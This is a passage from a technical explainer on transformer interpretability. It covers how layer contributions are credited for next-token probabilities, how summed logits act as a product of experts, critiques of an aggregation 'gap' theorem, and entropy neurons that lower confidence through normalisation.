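| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| anoi (the end of "Hanoi") | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.59 | 1.000 |

"Capital" was almost certain by layer 12, while most of the probability of "anoi" arrived at the end. Nguyen labels the 0.959 for "capital" as layer 12's share, but layer 12 is the first layer in the table, so its share includes whatever the eleven layers below it contributed. The "onset" at layer 12 therefore means layer 12 or earlier.

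The negative share means that the lens's probability for "capital" was 0.081 lower after layer 14 than after layer 13. Layer 15 reversed nearly all of that drop. Nguyen considers negative shares useful because they mark layers that work against the target token. Layer 14 may have done that here, or the lens may have read its stream badly. We can't tell which from the table.

Nguyen acknowledges that the method has not been validated and proposes two tests. The first checks whether harder tokens, such as those with a small gap between the leading logits, have later onsets. The second, more important test removes layers from the model. If the onset is meaningful, removing the onset layer should lower the target's probability more than removing a layer with little credit. The paper reports no results from either test, so its evidence consists of the algebra, numerical checks of it and one worked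 prompt.

### Why probability credit depends on order

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, all with a logit of zero. Two layers then each add 2 to A's logit. We keep the normalisation scale fixed.

| | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of A | Logit credit | Probability credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | | |
| After the earlier layer | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | +2 | +0.454 |
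| After the later layer | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | +2 | +0.178 |

The two layers make the same contribution, and direct logit attribution (DLA) gives them equal credit. IG-Lens gives whichever comes first about two and a half times as much credit as the other.

The later layer can also get the larger share of the increase in probability. If all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens start with a logit of zero, A has a probability of 0.00002. The earlier layer adds 10 to A's logit, which raises the probability to 0.305, and the later layer adds another 10, which raises it to 0.9999. The later layer's share is 0.695, more than twice the earlier one's. A given change in logit moves the probability most when the probability is near 0.5, and hardly at all when it is near zero or one.

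This also changes how to read the Vietnam table. The loss of 0.081 for "capital" took its probability from about 0.992 to 0.911, a drop of about 2.5 in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability and the combined probability of all other tokens. The gain of 0.180 for "anoi" at the same layer took its probability from 0.040 to 0.220, a rise of about 1.9 in log-odds. Although the probability of "capital" changed less, the evidence for it shifted more.

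Averaging the credit over both orders removes the dependence on order and gives each layer 0.316 in the three-token example. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes another method for the softmax inside attention, and the same algebra applies to the vocabulary softmax. It calculates a conversion rate between logits and probabilities from only the starting and final distributions. For token A in the example, the rate is 0.158 per logit, so each layer's +2 is again credited with 0.316. The two methods agree here because the contributions are identical, but they can differ when the contributions do. With either method, a contribution's effect on probability still depends on what the other layers added, so changing one layer's contribution in the example changes the credit of both.

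### Direct and total effects

DLA, isolated readings and IG-Lens all read a layer's contribution directly at the output. But every later layer receives that contribution as part of its input. Suppose layer 5 adds 1 to Paris's margin over Lyon, and layer 9 adds another 2, but only when layer 5's output is in the stream. Removing layer 5 then lowers the margin by 1 directly and by another 2 through layer 9.

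McGrath and colleagues use standard terms from causal analysis. The direct effect of a contribution, 1 here, is the change in the output when we alter that contribution and hold all others fixed. The total effect, 3 here, is the change when later layers also recompute their outputs. DLA approximates the direct effect of setting a contribution to zero, apart from the rescaling discussed above. Ablation measures the total effect by removing or replacing a layer's output and then running the rest of the model normally.

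An IG-Lens share measures the effect of adding a layer to a model with nothing after it, because a logit-lens reading leaves out all later contributions. It is therefore neither a direct nor a total effect. Nguyen acknowledges that the share leaves out the layer's influence on later layers, but recommends DLA-style methods to readers who want the total effect. By McGrath and colleagues' definitions, this recommendation is mistaken, because DLA leaves out the same influence.

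The difference can determine which parts of a model seem responsible for a prediction. In the models that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines, some heads collect information about the labels in a prompt's examples, and heads in the last six layers copy it into the prediction. DLA credits the later heads, even though they depend on the information the earlier heads collected.

McGrath and colleagues compared ablation with DLA on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the DLA value, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more after the ablation, and feed-forward blocks that had been lowering it did so less.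 In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers showed the opposite mismatch, with large total effects and almost no direct ones.

This compensation complicates Nguyen's proposed ablation test. Even if a layer supplies most of a token's probability in the intact model, removing it might do little harm because later layers make up for the loss. A failed test would therefore be weaker evidence against the onset measure than Nguyen suggests.

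DLA can also credit a component that has no real influence on the model's choice. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which an attention head in the first layer writes a vector and six heads in the third layer together erase about 90% of it. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", DLA gave the early head substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". This credit stayed much the same when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, so the head's output evidently didn't depend on the prompt. Most of its apparent support for "bottom" was an artefact, which was largely cancelled by the erasing heads' DLA values of the opposite sign. This is one head in a very small model, but it shows why a large DLA value needs to be checked.

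Activation patching, introduced above, provides such a check, and Janiak and colleagues recommend it. If $a(x)$ is a component's output on prompt $x$, and $m$ is the margin of interest, the effect of copying that output from $x_1$ into $x_2$ is

$$\Delta m = m\big(x_2;\ a \leftarrow a(x_1)\big) - m(x_2)$$

Patching includes a layer's effects through later layers, since they respond to the copied output. It can also test a specific difference, such as France versus Italy in otherwise identical prompts. Setting the output to zero removes it entirely, while replacing it with its dataset average removes only the information specific to this prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the choice of ablation can change which components a study identifies.

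Patching requires a separate run of the model for every component, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, while DLA gets all its shares from one run. Attribution patching is an approximation that needs less computation, using gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once from two forward runs and one backward run. Baroni and colleagues expected it to become more accurate in their GPT-2 without LayerNorm, but it didn't. Fixing the final scale makes direct effects exact, but indirect effects still pass through later attention and feed-forward blocks, which are themselves nonlinear.

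## Why does agreement sharpen a prediction, and when does conflict flatten it?

A layer's credit for a probability depends on what the other layers added, but its share of a logit doesn't, provided that the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. The simplest way to see how agreement and conflict affect confidence is therefore to hold the scale fixed and follow the logits. (A real model computes a new scale for every vector, which can change confidence by itself.)

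### Adding logits multiplies odds

Let $l_i^{(c)}$ be contribution $c$'s share of token $i$'s logit, as direct logit attribution computes it. These shares, including the embedding's, add up to the full logit $L_i$. Let $\Pi$ be the model's output distribution, and let $\pi^{(c)}$ be the softmax of contribution $c$'s shares alone, which is what the model would predict from that contribution and nothing else. Since the logarithm of the odds between two tokens equals their logit margin,

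$$\ln\frac{\Pi_i}{\Pi_j} = L_i - L_j = \sum_c \big(l_i^{(c)} - l_j^{(c)}\big) = \sum_c \ln\frac{\pi_i^{(c)}}{\pi_j^{(c)}}$$

The log-odds between two tokens therefore add across contributions, so the odds multiply. In the invented Paris table, the embedding gives Paris odds of 0.61 to 1 against Lyon, the attention block gives 20.1 to 1, and the feed-forward block gives 0.61 to 1. Their product is 7.4 to 1, the ratio in the output.

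Log-odds add up this way only between pairs of tokens, not for one token against all the others combined. In a vocabulary of three tokens, a contribution of (2, 0, 0) gives the first token log-odds of 1.31 against the rest, but two such contributions give 3.31 rather than 2.61.

Because the odds multiply for every pair, the whole output is the product of the contributions' own distributions, rescaled to add up to one:

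$$\Pi_i = \frac{\prod_c \pi_i^{(c)}}{\sum_j \prod_c \pi_j^{(c)}}$$

Statisticians call this a product of experts, a way of combining models that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1999. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves the formula for attention heads and notes that the same algebra applies to every other contribution. The formula only holds if each contribution's distribution is computed with the finished stream's scale, and reading a contribution in isolation doesn't keep that scale.

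To picture the product, suppose we independently draw one token from each contribution's distribution and keep the result only when all the tokens match. The kept tokens follow the output distribution exactly. A token therefore has a high output probability only if every contribution's distribution gives it a reasonable probability.

Averaging distributions produces what statisticians call a mixture. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) explain that a mixture's entropy has a floor set by its components, while a product can be much sharper than any of them. Averaging two identical distributions gives the same distribution. Multiplying even vague distributions can give a sharp prediction, as *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) points out. For example, a logit contribution of (0.5, 0, 0) gives the first of three tokens a probability of 0.45. Ten such contributions add up to (5, 0,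 0), which gives it 0.987. A model with dozens of layers can therefore give a token a probability near 1 even when each layer's contribution is small.

### Four worked sums

The table below combines two contributions over three tokens, A, B and C. The last column shows what the model would predict if it averaged the two distributions instead of adding the logits.

| Contributions | Top probability of each alone | Summed logits | Output for A, B, C | Average of the two distributions |
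|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 and 0.787 | (4, 0, 0) | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 |
| (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | 0.787 and 0.787 | (2, 2, 0) | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.447, 0.447, 0.107 |
| (6, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | 0.995 and 0.787 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.551, 0.395, 0.054 |
| (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) | 0.705 and 0.705 | (3, 4, 3) | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.370, 0.259, 0.370 |

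The first row is the earlier example of two layers that both favour A. Their combined output is sharper than either contribution alone, with an entropy of 0.26 bits instead of 0.96. When one layer favours A and the other favours B equally strongly, the two tokens tie at a probability of 0.468 and the output is flatter than either contribution alone, with an entropy of 1.28 bits. But C's probability also drops, from 0.107 under either contribution alone to 0.063, because neither layer supports it.

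The third row shows that conflict doesn't always flatten a prediction by much. The contribution favouring B has the same strength as before, but against a margin of 6 it lowers A's probability only from 0.995 to 0.980. An average would have given A just 0.551. To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ before a contribution arrives. Afterwards it is

$$p_i' = p_i\,\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{l_j}}$$

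Each token's probability is multiplied by its own boost, $e^{l_i}$, then divided by the average boost across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities so far. A token gains only if its boost is above that average. In the third row, B's boost is 7.4, but B starts at only 0.0025, so the average boost is 1.016 and A loses little probability. In the second row, B starts at 0.107, so the same boost raises the average to 1.68 and brings A down to 0.468.

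The order of the contributions doesn't affect the output, so we can also read the third row backwards. Adding the conflicting contribution (6, 0, 0) to a prediction that favours B at 0.787 produces a sharper one that favours A at 0.980. Conflict flattens a prediction when the two sides are roughly balanced. If one side is much stronger, the output favours that side's token and can be almost as peaked as it would be without the conflict.

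In the last row, one contribution ranks A first and the other ranks C first, but the model predicts B, which both rank second. Counting the layers that rank a token first is therefore a poor way to predict the output. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) describes the winner of a product of experts as the option least objectionable to all of them. Averaging the two sets of probabilities would have put B last. The output has an entropy of 1.41 bits, compared with 1.03 for each contribution, so conflict can produce a clear favourite even as it flattens the distribution.

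A single contribution can also block a token that several others support. If two contributions of (2, 0, 0) are added to one of (−6, 0, 0), the sum is (−2, 0, 0) and A's probability falls to 0.063. Averaging the three distributions would give A a probability of 0.525. *Machine Learning* calls this a veto. Because logits are finite, a veto in a transformer never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, and Karpowicz notes that a token with a small product can still be the most likely if its competitors' products are smaller.

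### Karpowicz's gap

Karpowicz, a researcher at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, argues that combining contributions itself creates confidence. He models a language model as an auction in which components bid with partial knowledge. He proves that, under certain conditions, no mechanism can have all four of these properties: honest reports from the components about what they know, a balanced account of the information they contribute, a benefit for every component with relevant knowledge, and the best answer the available knowledge allows.

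For transformers, an early version of the paper assumed that a model averages its heads' distributions, and warned that aggregation can create "false certainty". The later revision treats averaging separately and gives a new theorem for summed logits. It sets up a ledger for $m$ contributions, which he calls channels. Whichever token $y$ turns out to be the real next one, each channel pays a loss of $-\ln \pi_y^{(c)}$, and the model's output is credited with its own loss, $-\ln \Pi_y$. The books balance if the total is zero. Instead, they are always out by a positive amount:

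$$\Gamma = \sum_{c=1}^{m} \ln Z_c - \ln Z > 0$$

where $Z_c$ is the softmax total for channel $c$ alone and $Z$ is the total for the summed logits. The token $y$ has disappeared because its logit shares cancel.

The gap is positive whenever there are at least two channels and two tokens. Multiplying the totals $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ together produces one positive term for every way of picking one token per channel. $Z$ contains only the terms in which the token is the same for every channel, so the product is larger than $Z$. For example, when two channels both contribute (2, 0, 0), each total is 9.39 and their product is 88.15. The terms with matching tokens add up to 56.60, so the gap is the logarithm of 88.15/56.60, which is 0.443.

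The same calculation shows that if each channel draws a token independently, the chance that they all draw the same one is $e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gap. For the two contributions of (2, 0, 0), that chance is 0.64. A larger $\Gamma$ means that the channels would match less often.

Karpowicz splits the gap into two parts:

$$\Gamma = (m-1)\,R_{1/m}(\Pi) + D$$

$R_{1/m}(\Pi)$ is the Rényi entropy of the output, a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to unlikely tokens. Its general definition is

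$$R_\alpha(\Pi) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln\sum_i \Pi_i^{\alpha}$$

and here $\alpha$ is $1/m$. It is zero for a certain prediction and equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size for a flat one. The other part, $D$, depends on how much the channels differ:

$$D = \sum_{c=1}^{m} \mathrm{LSE}\big(l^{(c)}\big) - m\,\mathrm{LSE}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} l^{(c)}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{LSE}(v) = \ln\sum_y e^{v_y}$$

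LSE, the logarithm of a softmax total, is convex. Its average over the channels is therefore at least as large as its value at the average channel, so $D$ can't be negative. $D$ is zero exactly when all the channels have the same distribution. All these quantities use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

His example is a one-block transformer with a six-token vocabulary, no final normalisation and the prompt "The quick brown". Of its four channels, the embedding favours "brown", one attention head favours "fox" with a probability of 0.473, another head favours "dog" with 0.267, and the feed-forward block favours no token strongly. The output ranks "fox" first with a probability of 0.316. The gap is 5.563 nats, of which the entropy part is 5.268 and $D$ is 0.295.

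### Does the gap measure excess confidence?

Karpowicz calls $D$ the "excess-confidence term" and says that $\Gamma$ measures how much more confident the aggregation is than its parts. We can test these descriptions on the four worked sums and on an additional pair of contributions that are all zeros.

| Contributions | Top probability in the output | Γ | Entropy part | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0 |
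| (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | 0.468 | 1.720 | 0.965 | 0.755 |
| (6, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | 0.980 | 2.224 | 0.319 | 1.905 |
| (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) | 0.576 | 2.147 | 1.037 | 1.109 |
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

In the top row, the output is more confident than either contribution, yet $D$ is zero. In the second row, the output is flatter than either contribution, and $D$ is 0.755. The name "excess confidence" therefore doesn't fit $D$, but $D$ makes sense as a measure of disagreement, which is how the paper also describes it.

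$\Gamma$ does no better. Two contributions that favour nothing have a larger gap than two that agree on A, because the entropy part grows as the output becomes flatter. Most of the toy transformer's 5.563 nats also comes from the model's uncertainty, since a completely flat output over six tokens would have an entropy part of 5.375 nats. The model's output is also less confident about "fox" than the head that favours it.

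The mismatch arises because the ledger compares the sum of $m$ losses with a single loss, which gives the output an advantage from the start. In the earlier example of two agreeing contributions, if A is the right token, each contribution's loss is 0.240 and the output's is 0.036. If C is right, each contribution's loss is 2.240 and the output's is 4.036. Combining the contributions makes the prediction much worse in the second case, but the ledger gives 0.443 in both.

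Karpowicz acknowledges most of these limits in the revised paper. He writes that the combined output need not be more confident than its parts, that he chose the accounting rule and transformers don't require it, and that $\Gamma$ does not measure whether an answer is true or well supported. In his toy example, the gap is positive even though the prediction, "fox", is correct. Since the gap is positive for every set of finite contributions, its sign can't distinguish hallucinations from correct answers.

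He also points out that $\Gamma$ depends on how one divides the model into channels. Treating the toy model's two heads as one channel lowers the gap from 5.563 to 3.726 without changing the logits or the output. Listing an extra channel that contributes nothing raises the gap by 1.79, the logarithm of six. Anyone comparing gaps between models with different numbers of layers would therefore largely be measuring the number of layers. The theorem also requires contributions that add up exactly to the logits, so one must divide a larger model's normalisation among the channels before applying it.

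The product formula still holds, and the measure of disagreement is still useful for a fixed set of channels. The theorem doesn't establish that aggregation makes transformers overconfident. To establish that, we need to know whether the agreeing contributions draw on separate evidence.

### When agreement counts the same evidence twice

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three ways for a group to combine its members' probabilities. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Geometric pooling takes their geometric mean and rescales it, which amounts to averaging the logits. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities and rescales, which amounts to adding the logits, as a transformer does.

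Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at an 80% chance of rain. Linear and geometric pooling both give 80%, while multiplicative pooling multiplies their 4-to-1 odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The 80% figure is right if both forecasters read the same weather report, because the second opinion adds nothing, and 94% is right if their evidence is independent. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when opinions are based on shared information and multiplicative pooling when they are based on private information.

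Dietrich and List also warn that, if the aim is to reflect the evidence, it can be a mistake for a group to adopt the opinion all its members share, as linear pooling always does. When the forecasters have separate evidence, their agreement is itself a reason to be more confident than either of them.

A transformer adds the logits whether or not its contributions are independent. Karpowicz notes that if the same evidence appears in all $m$ channels, the output counts it $m$ times. A clue that favours Paris over Lyon by 3 to 1 would give odds of 81 to 1 if it appeared in all four of four channels.

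Layers have many opportunities to repeat one another. Later layers read what earlier ones wrote, so layer 20 can add support for Paris because layer 5 did, without finding any new evidence. Attention heads in the same layer don't read one another's outputs, but they all read the same streams. In the toy transformer, both heads rely on the word "brown", and the feed-forward block reads what the heads wrote. McGrath and colleagues' ablation study showed this dependence in a real model, where removing one layer changed what later layers contributed.

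However, repeated evidence doesn't have to make the model overconfident. Each forecaster in the example states a complete, calibrated opinion, but a layer doesn't have to, because the training loss depends only on the final output. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.787 for A, with the rest split evenly between B and C. A model that counts the evidence twice gives A 0.965, and its average loss is 0.89 nats, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives the justified probabilities. Training therefore pushes the layers to shrink their contributions until the total is about right. For example, two layers can each add (1, 0, 0) to the logits in response to the same clue and together produce the justified 0.787.

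How well this correction works depends on the training, and it applies on average over text like the training data. On an unusual prompt, two layers that normally respond to different clues might both respond to the same one, and their sum would then overstate the evidence. This would not be detectable from the logits or the top probability, since two contributions of (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.965 whether the later layer found something new or copied the earlier one.

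Patching can help tell these cases apart. A researcher could replace layer 5's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measure layer 20's share of the margin again. If the share disappears, layer 20's contribution depended on layer 5. If the share stays the same, it didn't, although both layers' contributions could still depend on the same word in the prompt.

### Is diversity among layers good for accuracy?

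If agreement can be mere repetition, some disagreement among layers might be useful. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, make this argument using a result about groups of predictors from 1994. Take one token, and let $u_i$ be its logit share from contribution $i$, $\bar u$ the average share over all $n$ contributions, and $\hat u$ the correct value. Then

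$$(\hat u - \bar u)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat u - u_i)^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\bar u - u_i)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Averaging this over the vocabulary gives the version in the paper. Bias is the average squared distance of the contributions from the correct value, and diversity is their average squared distance from their own mean. If the correct value is 4 and two contributions both give 2, the bias is 4, the diversity is 0 and the squared error is 4. If they give 2 and 6, the bias is still 4, but the diversity is also 4 and the squared error is 0, because the mistakes cancel.

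In the equation, more disagreement among the layers' contributions is better when their bias is held fixed, but changing one usually changes the other. Kamigaito and colleagues show that bias and disagreement share a term, so bringing each layer closer to the correct value can also reduce the disagreement, which would be zero if every layer were exactly right.

The decomposition also provides little information about confidence. Kamigaito and colleagues replace the sum of the contributions with their average, which keeps the same top token but changes how peaked the distribution is. Most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tested have 65 contributions: one embedding, 32 attention blocks and 32 feed-forward blocks. If such a model has a margin of 6.5 between two options, the sum gives the leading option a probability of 0.998. Dividing by 65 reduces the margin to 0.1 and the probability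 to 0.525. In their limitations section, Kamigaito and colleagues acknowledge a possible gap for uncertainty estimation and calibration.

Contributions can be diverse without conflicting. For example, (2, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) favour the same token but differ in size, and their diversity, averaged over the three tokens, is 1.33. Contributions of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) favour different tokens, yet their diversity is only 0.17. A block that writes large vectors can therefore increase diversity even when it favours the same token as the other blocks.

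A second version of the argument uses information theory and comes closer to the problem of double counting. It asks how much the contributions $U$ jointly reveal about the correct label $Y$:

$$I(U;Y) = \underbrace{\sum_i I(u_i;Y)}_{\text{relevancy}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(U \mid Y)}_{\text{conditional redundancy}} - \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(U)}_{\text{redundancy}}$$

Relevancy is the sum of the information each contribution gives about the label on its own. Redundancy measures how much the contributions depend on one another, and conditional redundancy measures the same dependence once the label is known. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and two layers' contributions each match it exactly. Relevancy is 2 bits, redundancy is 1 and conditional redundancy is 0, so together the contributions give 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit. Adding logits doesn't subtract the overlap, so a transformer has to learn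 contributions that already account for it.

When the contributions are independent given the label, each new one adds less information about the label than it would have added to a smaller set. Kamigaito and colleagues connect this to the diminishing returns from making models larger. They also claim that, without this independence, an extra contribution can lower the joint information. That is wrong for a fixed set of contributions, because adding one can't remove information the others provide about the label. A deeper model can still perform worse, since it is a different model with newly trained layers, and its sum may not use all the available information.

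Kamigaito and colleagues tested 16 open models, from 125 million to 14.7 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They used up to 2,000 examples per task and restricted the answers to the listed options. The squared error of the averaged prediction correlated strongly with accuracy, which isn't surprising because calculating that error requires the correct answers. Diversity correlated only moderately with accuracy, and the pattern changed from task to task. A strong correlation with diversity would have been more useful because diversity can be measured without the correct answers.

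Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the diversity, although attention blocks are just as numerous. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that attention layers need more diversity, but the difference could also arise because feed-forward blocks output larger vectors. In models with at least a billion parameters, the benefit of extra layers shrank with depth, and accuracy sometimes fell. These models also differ in their training data and design, so depth may not be the cause.

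These experiments don't directly test the equation. Many sets of logits give the same probabilities, so there is no unique correct set to compare with. Kamigaito and colleagues therefore computed the error and the bias from probabilities, so the error no longer equals the bias minus the diversity. For the smallest model on a news-classification task, the bias is 18.6 and the diversity is 6.2. The equation would require an error of 12.4, but the measured error is 18.5. The researchers didn't estimate the information-theoretic quantities, which would require probability densities that are hard to compute.

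The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of MobileLLM, a family of small models from Meta. Both have 125 million parameters, but one uses its layers repeatedly, so it has 121 contributions instead of 61. The version that reuses layers has lower average diversity (1.8 compared with 12.2) and slightly lower average accuracy (45.6% compared with 46.3%). At 350 million parameters, the version that reuses layers is also less accurate, at 44.3% compared with 46.0%.

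Kamigaito and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to low diversity. This is plausible, since a layer that runs twice may well produce similar output both times, but these models are too weak to settle it. Random guessing would average about 42% on the eight tasks. The averaged predictions also have almost exactly the same errors as a model that gives every option equal probability, such as 25.0 on most of the two-option tasks. Dividing the logits by 61 or more would tend to produce these errors even if the model itself clearly favored one option.

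## How can a layer change confidence without favouring any token?

The sums in the previous section kept the scale of the final normalisation fixed. In a real model, every contribution also changes that scale, which affects all the logit margins at once. A layer can therefore make the output flatter or more peaked without favouring any particular token.

### Only the direction of the stream counts

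For a stream $r$ with $d$ entries, RMSNorm is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \sigma(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k r_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

and LayerNorm is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (r_k-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\gamma$ is the learned gain, $\beta$ is the learned offset and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As with a contribution read in isolation, doubling the whole stream leaves the output unchanged (ignoring $\epsilon$).

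With RMSNorm, $\sigma(r)$ is the stream's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The logit margin between tokens $i$ and $j$ is therefore

$$L_i - L_j = \frac{w \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w\rVert \cos\theta, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_i - u_j)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the stream and $w$, the direction that favours $i$ over $j$. Contributions that agree on $i$ sharpen the prediction only by turning the stream towards $w$. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the margin has a ceiling. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), where the first entry lies along $w$ and the second is at right angles to it, and the margin is 3. Adding (3, 0) twice would raise the margin to 6 and then 9 if the scale were fixed. With normalisation it rises to 4.16 and then 4.57, and it never passes 5.

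Suppose a layer's contribution points in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. It adds nothing to any logit before normalisation, but if it lengthens the stream, normalisation shrinks every margin. Take a stream of length 10 that gives a margin of 4 between two tokens, and add such a contribution of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The new length is 20, because $10^2 + 17.3^2 \approx 20^2$. The margin falls to 2, and the favoured token's probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881. Dividing all the logits by a temperature of 2 would have the same effect. A contribution that cancels part of the stream in such a direction shortens the stream and sharpens the prediction.

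Direct logit attribution doesn't attribute the halved margin to this contribution, because it holds the scale fixed. Reading the contribution in isolation doesn't reveal the effect either, because it gives a flat distribution. The effect is visible when comparing logit lens readings from before and after the contribution is added, since each reading uses its own scale.

Flattening by scale also differs from flattening by conflict. The following examples use each method to lower the top probability of the same prediction by about the same amount.

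| | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| After a contribution that favours B | 4, 3.28, 0 | 0.664 | 0.323 | 0.012 |
| After the stream doubles in length | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Conflict raises one rival and slightly lowers C. The change of scale makes C more than five times as likely, although nothing supported it. The ranking stays the same. (LayerNorm's offset is an exception to this, because it adds a fixed amount to each logit that doesn't shrink with the rest.)

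### Entropy neurons

Language models seem to use this mechanism. A neuron is one activation in a feed-forward block, together with the fixed output vector it scales. Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed in 2023 that some GPT-2 neurons have long output vectors but hardly interact with the unembedding. Wes Gurnee and colleagues independently rediscovered these neurons and named them entropy neurons, because artificially raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising those of other neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how entropy neurons act.

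They searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where the output goes straight to the final normalisation. For each neuron's output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, they computed

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. A low value means that the neuron pushes all the logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weight decay penalises long output vectors, so training should have shrunk these neurons if they were useless. Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons with long vectors and low LogitVar.

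Stolfo and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding, which finds a set of perpendicular directions in the stream and measures how strongly the unembedding responds to each one. GPT-2 Small has 768 of these directions, and the response drops almost to zero at around the 755th. They call the last dozen or so an effective null space, and all six neurons write almost entirely into it. This is surprising because the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could respond to every direction.

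To check that the neurons act through the normalisation, they did the following:

1. Compute the neuron's average activation $\bar n$ over a sample of text.
2. At each position, replace the actual activation $n$ with this average, which changes the final stream to $r + (\bar n - n)\,w_{\text{out}}$.
3. Recompute the normalisation and measure the absolute change in loss. The average change is the total effect.
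4. Repeat the measurement with LayerNorm's denominator held at its original value. This gives the direct effect.

No layer follows the last one, so any difference between the total and direct effects of a neuron there comes from the rescaling. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, 100 randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference between the two. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, in some cases many times larger.

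Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on subtracting the mean. They estimate the part of a neuron's effect that passes through the normalisation as one minus the ratio of direct to total effect. This estimate was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Both effects are averages of absolute changes, so the estimate isn't a true percentage and can even be negative, but normalisation clearly explains less of the effect in Pythia and Gemma.

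Dropout may explain some of the variation. This training technique sets random entries of a vector to zero, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, and the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and Stolfo and colleagues note that entropy neurons could also form without dropout.

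### Why a model would lower its own confidence

In the example above, halving a margin of 4 raises the loss by 0.11 nats if the favoured token is right and lowers it by 1.89 nats if it is wrong. The change therefore lowers the average loss whenever the favoured token is wrong more than about 5.4% of the time.

Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer appears to protect the model in this way. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared the loss on individual tokens. They found that the neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. For example, one web page misspelt a treatment as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model confidently predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's high activation reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same trade-off.

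The effect is largest on repeated text. GPT-2 has attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that the second half of each text was highly predictable. In that half, the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the researchers capped neuron 2378 at its average from the first half, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. On natural text with a repeated string of six tokens, it fell by up to 20%.

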